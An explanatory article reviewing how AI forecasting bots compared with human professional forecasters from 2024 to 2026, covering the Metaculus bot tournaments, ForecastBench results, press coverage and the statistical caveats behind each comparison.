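The choice of language model mattered most. In the first tournament, Metaculus's bot came 4th with GPT-4o. The same bot with the older GPT-3.5 came last, and would have scored better by answering 50% every time. A Metac Bot running o1 won the Q1 2025 tournament, and one running o3 came second in Q2.

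These bots were very simple. Most ran one news search, put the results into a prompt of about thirty lines, made five forecasts and combined them. The prompt included instructions to give the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, and one scenario for each answer. It also noted that the world changes slowly, a sensible reminder for models that overestimate how much will happen.

The Metac Bots did well partly because Metaculus was willing to pay for o1 and o3, which few competitors used. Comparing bots that use the same model is a fairer test of the scaffold (the search tools, prompts and averaging steps around a model).

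Wilson and Bash found that two bots using GPT-4o had very different results in Q1. The hobbyist bot twsummerbot, which used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, came 8th with an average spot peer score of 5.51, while the Metac Bot with GPT-4o came 44th of 45 with −5.53. The intervals for the two scores did not overlap. Twsummerbot let the model decide which tools to call, but Metaculus could not tell which part of the design had made the difference.

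In Q2 the best example of a bot outperforming the simple version of its model was TomL2bot, which came 8th with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the Metac Bot with that model came 18th. TomL2bot's maker was a former Metaculus employee who had written the original Metac Bot prompts. He limited how close to 0% or 100% his bot's forecasts could go, which protected it from the heavy penalty for a confident mistake. The overall winner, Panshul42, wrote one research report on how often similar events had happened in the past and another on the specific situation. It beat the Metac Bot with o3 by 5,899 points to 5,131, a difference well within the margin of error. Most other bots had little or no advantage over the simple version of their model.

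Among 19 bot makers who answered a survey after Q2, the time spent on a bot also correlated only weakly with its score (0.20). The three best bots from outside Metaculus came from students and hobbyists, ahead of the companies. Bots that averaged several forecasts scored about 1,800 points more than those that made only one. Nearly all the answers came from prize winners, so the survey is weak evidence about why other bots lost. One bot maker wrote after Q1 that he was quitting because a one-line request to a leading model did better than nine months of his work.

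### Lu's comparison of models and experts

Lu tested twelve models on questions from the 2024 tournaments, 334 from July to September and 130 from October to December. Each model received up to thirty short summaries of news articles and made five forecasts per question. On the July to September questions, o3 had the best Brier score, 0.135, compared with 0.188 for GPT-4o. For the October to December questions, the articles had been saved when the questions opened, so they could not include later edits. o3's score on these was almost the same, at 0.138.

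When Lu asked o3 to write a script in which Nate Silver and the psychologist Philip Tetlock discuss the outcome, its score on the first set worsened to 0.199.

The experts' average Brier score was 0.157, worse than o3's average of 0.135. Lu gave the experts' score as 0.0225, far ahead of any model, but that figure is their median across questions. A forecaster's median Brier score is usually much lower than the average, because a few bad misses raise the average and hardly affect the median.

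That doesn't show that o3 is ahead, because the experts answered only 157 of the 334 questions, and those may have been harder. On the smaller set, the experts averaged 0.122 over 41 questions and the best model averaged 0.131 over 130. Both differences are within the margin of error. To settle this, Lu would have to score the experts and the models on the same questions, as Metaculus does. The claim that models beat the crowd has the same flaw, because the crowd's 0.149 comes from a different set of questions in Halawi's paper.

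### Press coverage in 2025

On 7 May 2025, Vox published Dylan Matthews's article *Why humans are still much better than AI at forecasting the future*. Its headline contradicted the previous year's claims that AI forecasting was superhuman. Metaculus had by then released only the two results from 2024, and the later one came from the only season in which the Pros had no significant lead. "Much better" was therefore a bold summary of the Metaculus evidence in May, though the next two results supported it.

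By September, headlines had shifted in favor of the AIs. TIME reported that an AI had finished in the top ten of the Metaculus Summer Cup. The blog post *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025) relayed this as news that the human competitors were losing.

The two stories are about different contests. The cup is open to anyone and ranks individuals by total points, so people who answer only a few questions finish low however good their forecasts are. A Metac Bot with Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the same Summer Cup, but it also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

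Luck also matters when there are few questions. In the cup for the first quarter of 2025, the Metac Bot with o1 came 25th of 617. It had been 34th until Metaculus scored a question about how well the Metac Bots would rank, which the bot had forecast better than the crowd.

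## The gap narrows, autumn 2025 to December 2026

Metaculus ran another bot tournament in autumn 2025 but published no comparison with the Pros for that season. In the next comparison, in spring 2026, the Pros led by 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Without a measurement in between, it is unclear whether the gap narrowed suddenly or over several months.

### Scaffolds begin to matter

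In the first four tournaments, most bot makers could do little better than if they had given a simple prompt to the best available language model. That changed in autumn 2025, when the best simple-prompt bot came 14th of 134. In spring 2026 the best one came 18th of 173, and for the first time none of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten.

By then most competitors had equally good models. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers after the autumn tournament, and 34 of them were using one of the leading models. The five best bots beat a simple bot running GPT-5 by 5 to 11 points per question. Simple bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold was worth about nine months of model progress. That estimate is probably a little high, because Metaculus chose the five bots after seeing their scores, and the top scores in a large field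 tend to be partly luck.

Prize-winning bots called a language model about 28 times per question, compared with 7 times for the others, and drew on more sources of news and research. The extra calls and sources may not be what made them better, since a developer who pays for them may also be more careful about everything else. The pattern does fit GreeneiBot2, the spring 2026 winner, which according to its maker runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, and combines several forecasts.

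### "By a large margin"

In May 2026, Metaculus wrote in a summary of its findings that the Pros had led every quarter "by a large margin". The spring tournament had stopped taking forecasts a month earlier, but Metaculus had not yet published the results, so the latest comparison supporting that statement was almost a year old.

Metaculus also estimated that the bots would catch up with the Pros around June 2027, by extending a straight line through the scores on its leaderboard of simple bots. The best model there was about 16 points behind the Pros. The date is rough, since at a gain of 0.9 points a month the bots would catch up several months later. Metaculus warned that the trend might not stay linear and that the Pros might improve too, since they can also use language models.

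The projection covered only simple bots. The bot teams that nearly matched the Pros in 2026 used much better scaffolds, so their results don't show that the projection was wrong.

### The two comparisons of 2026

Wilson published the spring result on 2 September and the summer result on 1 December.

| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bots entered | 173 | 274 |
| Head-to-head score | −1.25 | −0.26 |
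| 95% interval | −4.87 to 2.37 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the p-value) |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.49 | 0.935 |
| Pros ahead of every bot | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pros in the individual top ten | 9 | 6 |

The score improved by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error of the change and too much to be noise. The 2025 result was the Pros' best, so their lead was likely to shrink somewhat anyway, but the spring score is also more than four standard errors above the average of the first four tournaments. From spring to summer the score changed by one point, with a standard error of more than three.

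A different mix of questions explains little of the improvement. Multiple choice, the bots' weakest format, fell from 18% of the shared questions to 9%. If the 2025 bots had kept their average score on each format but faced the spring 2026 mix, they would have scored about −18.7 instead of −20.03. The bots improved on all three formats. On numeric questions, they went from 23.2 points behind the Pros to 3.47 ahead, though the sample was small.

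Newer models alone probably don't explain it either. Metaculus's simple bot with OpenAI's o3 came second in the 2025 tournament. When Metaculus ranked its own bots against one another in spring 2026, o3 still came fourth, about three points behind the leader, GPT-5.1, and their intervals overlapped. But competitors could switch models during the season, while Metaculus's bots stayed the same. Nine of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered the spring survey had used the newer GPT-5.4. The survey can't separate the effect of that model from that of their scaffolds.

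### What a small gap can and cannot show

The spring interval ranges from a small bot lead to a Pro lead of almost five points, which would mean that the bots gave the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the Pros did. Both intervals exclude a gap of 8.9 points, the Pros' narrowest lead before 2026.

The summer score is closer to zero but less precise. Its interval is nearly twice as wide as the spring interval, so a Pro lead of six points would be consistent with the summer result but not the spring result.

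The published p-values make the change from spring to summer look bigger than it was because they come from different tests. Metaculus gave 0.247 for spring, from a one-sided test of whether the Pros were ahead. Wilson gave 0.935 for summer, from a two-sided test of whether either team was ahead. The two-sided figure for spring is about 0.49. The choice of test also determines whether the Pros' lead in the last quarter of 2024 was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The two-sided p-value was 0.079, but a one-sided test would have given about 0.04.

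The Pros also did better on 64% of the spring questions. If each team had an even chance on every question, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen less than 1% of the time. However, a team can win most questions by being more confident, even if its forecasts are no better on average. Suppose the Pros give an event a 5% chance and the bots give it 10%. The Pros gain 5.4 points if the event doesn't happen and lose 69.3 if it does. If the true chance is about 7%, the two forecasts are equally good on average, but the Pros win about 93 times out of 100. The spring average was so close because many of the bots' wins were larger than the Pros' wins.

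### Why individual Pros still beat individual bots

In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot, although the Pro and bot teams nearly tied. Combining forecasts helped the bots. The top bot alone trailed the Pro team by 4.51 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed by around two. If one bot misreads a question or misses an article, its forecast has little effect on the median unless other bots make the same mistake. But the differences between these team sizes are within the noise, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

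Combining forecasts probably helps the Pros less. They share their forecasts and comments, so each Pro's final forecast may already reflect much of what the other nine know.

The spring results were the opposite of what Metaculus had suggested in May, which was that bots might soon match individual Pros but not the Pro team.

The individual ranking also depends on participation, because Metaculus adds up points across questions. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, but its average score per question was higher than that of six of the ten Pros. The interval around that average was wide, from 11 to 35 points, and the bot might have done worse on the questions it didn't answer.

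By summer only four Pros were ahead of every bot. Some of that change could come from the larger field, since 274 bots have more chances at a lucky season than 173. Adding weak bots to the bot team does not help. The combined forecast of all 274 scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the 2024 bot team was.

### "The AI Superforecasters Are Here"

On 2 July, before the spring results were published, Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best bots had roughly caught up with the best people. He concluded, more cautiously than the title suggests, that the two were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and humans slightly better elsewhere.

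Part of Alexander's evidence was what founders told him about their profits. One said his bot had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander recognized that such profits could come from speed as much as accuracy, because a bot can check hundreds of markets for bad prices while a person studies one. People whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk about it at a conference.

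He also extended Metaculus's trend line to July and added nine months of progress to account for a good scaffold. That put the best bots at about 31 points and the Pros at 36, so he expected parity in about six months. The bot team had come within 1.25 points of the Pro team in the tournament that ended in April, but his estimate was for individual bots.

### Likely parity on ForecastBench

Later that month the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs *ForecastBench*, found that several AI systems had probably caught up on its benchmark too. Half of the questions are about data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In March, superforecasters had still led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on the market questions, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. A perfect score is 100, and answering 50% to every question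 scores 50.

By July, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Across the whole benchmark, the institute found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and Cassi's system (one-sided p = 0.41), or between the superforecasters and systems from xAI (0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (0.14).

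This comparison's main weakness is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024. The AI systems have answered newer questions, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on them, and it acknowledged that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

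### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected to the institute's claim in *Not So Fast*. It complained that the baseline was old, and that the superforecasters in 2024 had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas in Good Judgment's own work they discuss questions and revise their answers. It also thought many of the market questions were too easy to answer from a database, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

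Its most serious objection was that models could be copying market prices. On *ForecastBench*, models may see the current market price for a question, and the institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system that copies a good market can score as well as a superforecaster without adding any information. This doesn't prove that Cassi's system copies prices, but a ranking against superforecasters cannot rule it out.

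Good Judgment also cited a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters had beaten the market on the same kind of decision. In September 2025 they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. This is a small amount of evidence on a narrow subject. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight such decisions a year, and a correct forecast of 100% scores about eight points more than one of 92% on Metaculus's scale.

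Finally, Good Judgment quoted Metaculus's statement that the Pros led "by a large margin". Within weeks, the spring results made that argument out of date. Those results are also harder for Good Judgment to dismiss than the *ForecastBench* results, because Metaculus's rules already address most of its objections, including those about old forecasts, working alone and copying. Its reservation that Metaculus's questions are all short-term still applies.

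### A sceptic changes his mind

In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who writes about the field, argued that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In August 2026, he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that they were now close. By then he was working with Preseen, which makes forecasting bots, so he saw the technology up close but also had a stake in the answer.

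He had come to think that human judgment mattered less than he had assumed, since people often use it when proper analysis would take too long. A bot can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board, and for another, about the Pope's travel, it followed Vatican newsletters. He still saw weaknesses, including overconfidence and trouble reading some web pages.

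### The Metaculus Cups

Alexander and de Neufville pointed to the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In the summer 2025 cup, a bot from the company Mantic finished eighth. In the spring 2026 cup, humans took the first two places and a Preseen bot came third.

In early July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer 2026 cup. On 20 August, with the cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. The next cup ends on 1 January 2027.

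These rankings are weaker evidence than the Pro comparison. A cup has only about fifty or sixty questions, and most of the human entrants are amateurs, as Metaculus's Ben Wilson noted in the press report relayed by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours. Only two of the ten leading humans in spring were in the top ten again partway through the summer, which suggests that luck strongly affects the rankings. As in summer 2025, the rankings also depended on how actively entrants took part. Metaculus's simple bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, but it was also 33rd among the 54 most active. De Neufville called the cups "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

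On 19 November, Alexander (2026) went further than he had in July, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. He cited *ForecastBench* and the cup. The summer comparison with the Pros, published twelve days later, is better evidence that AI forecasters were close to the Pros than that they beat them.

He also described questions on which the bots had not caught up or had not been tested. In an experiment about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The best humans and the best bots have also both been wrong about the progress of AI itself, and a head-to-head score cannot detect a mistake they share. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve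 one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did.

### Is there a ceiling?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly those working in teams with simple tools. They think much of what happens in politics is unpredictable, and that skilled people are already near the limit of how well it can be forecast. Alexander quoted the prediction in July as one he had never been able to refute.

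The 2026 tie between bots and a team of Pros is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's view, which ruled out a meaningful AI lead. A tie could mean that forecasting has a ceiling near the human level, or that bots are still improving and were passing that level at the time. Two seasons with almost the same score are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Metaculus's overall score is also an imperfect test of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, because it combines geopolitics with subjects such as sports, space and cryptocurrencies. A clear and lasting bot lead on the geopolitical questions alone would count against it, but they did not say how large a "meaningful" lead would have to be. Alexander expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two, by July 2028.
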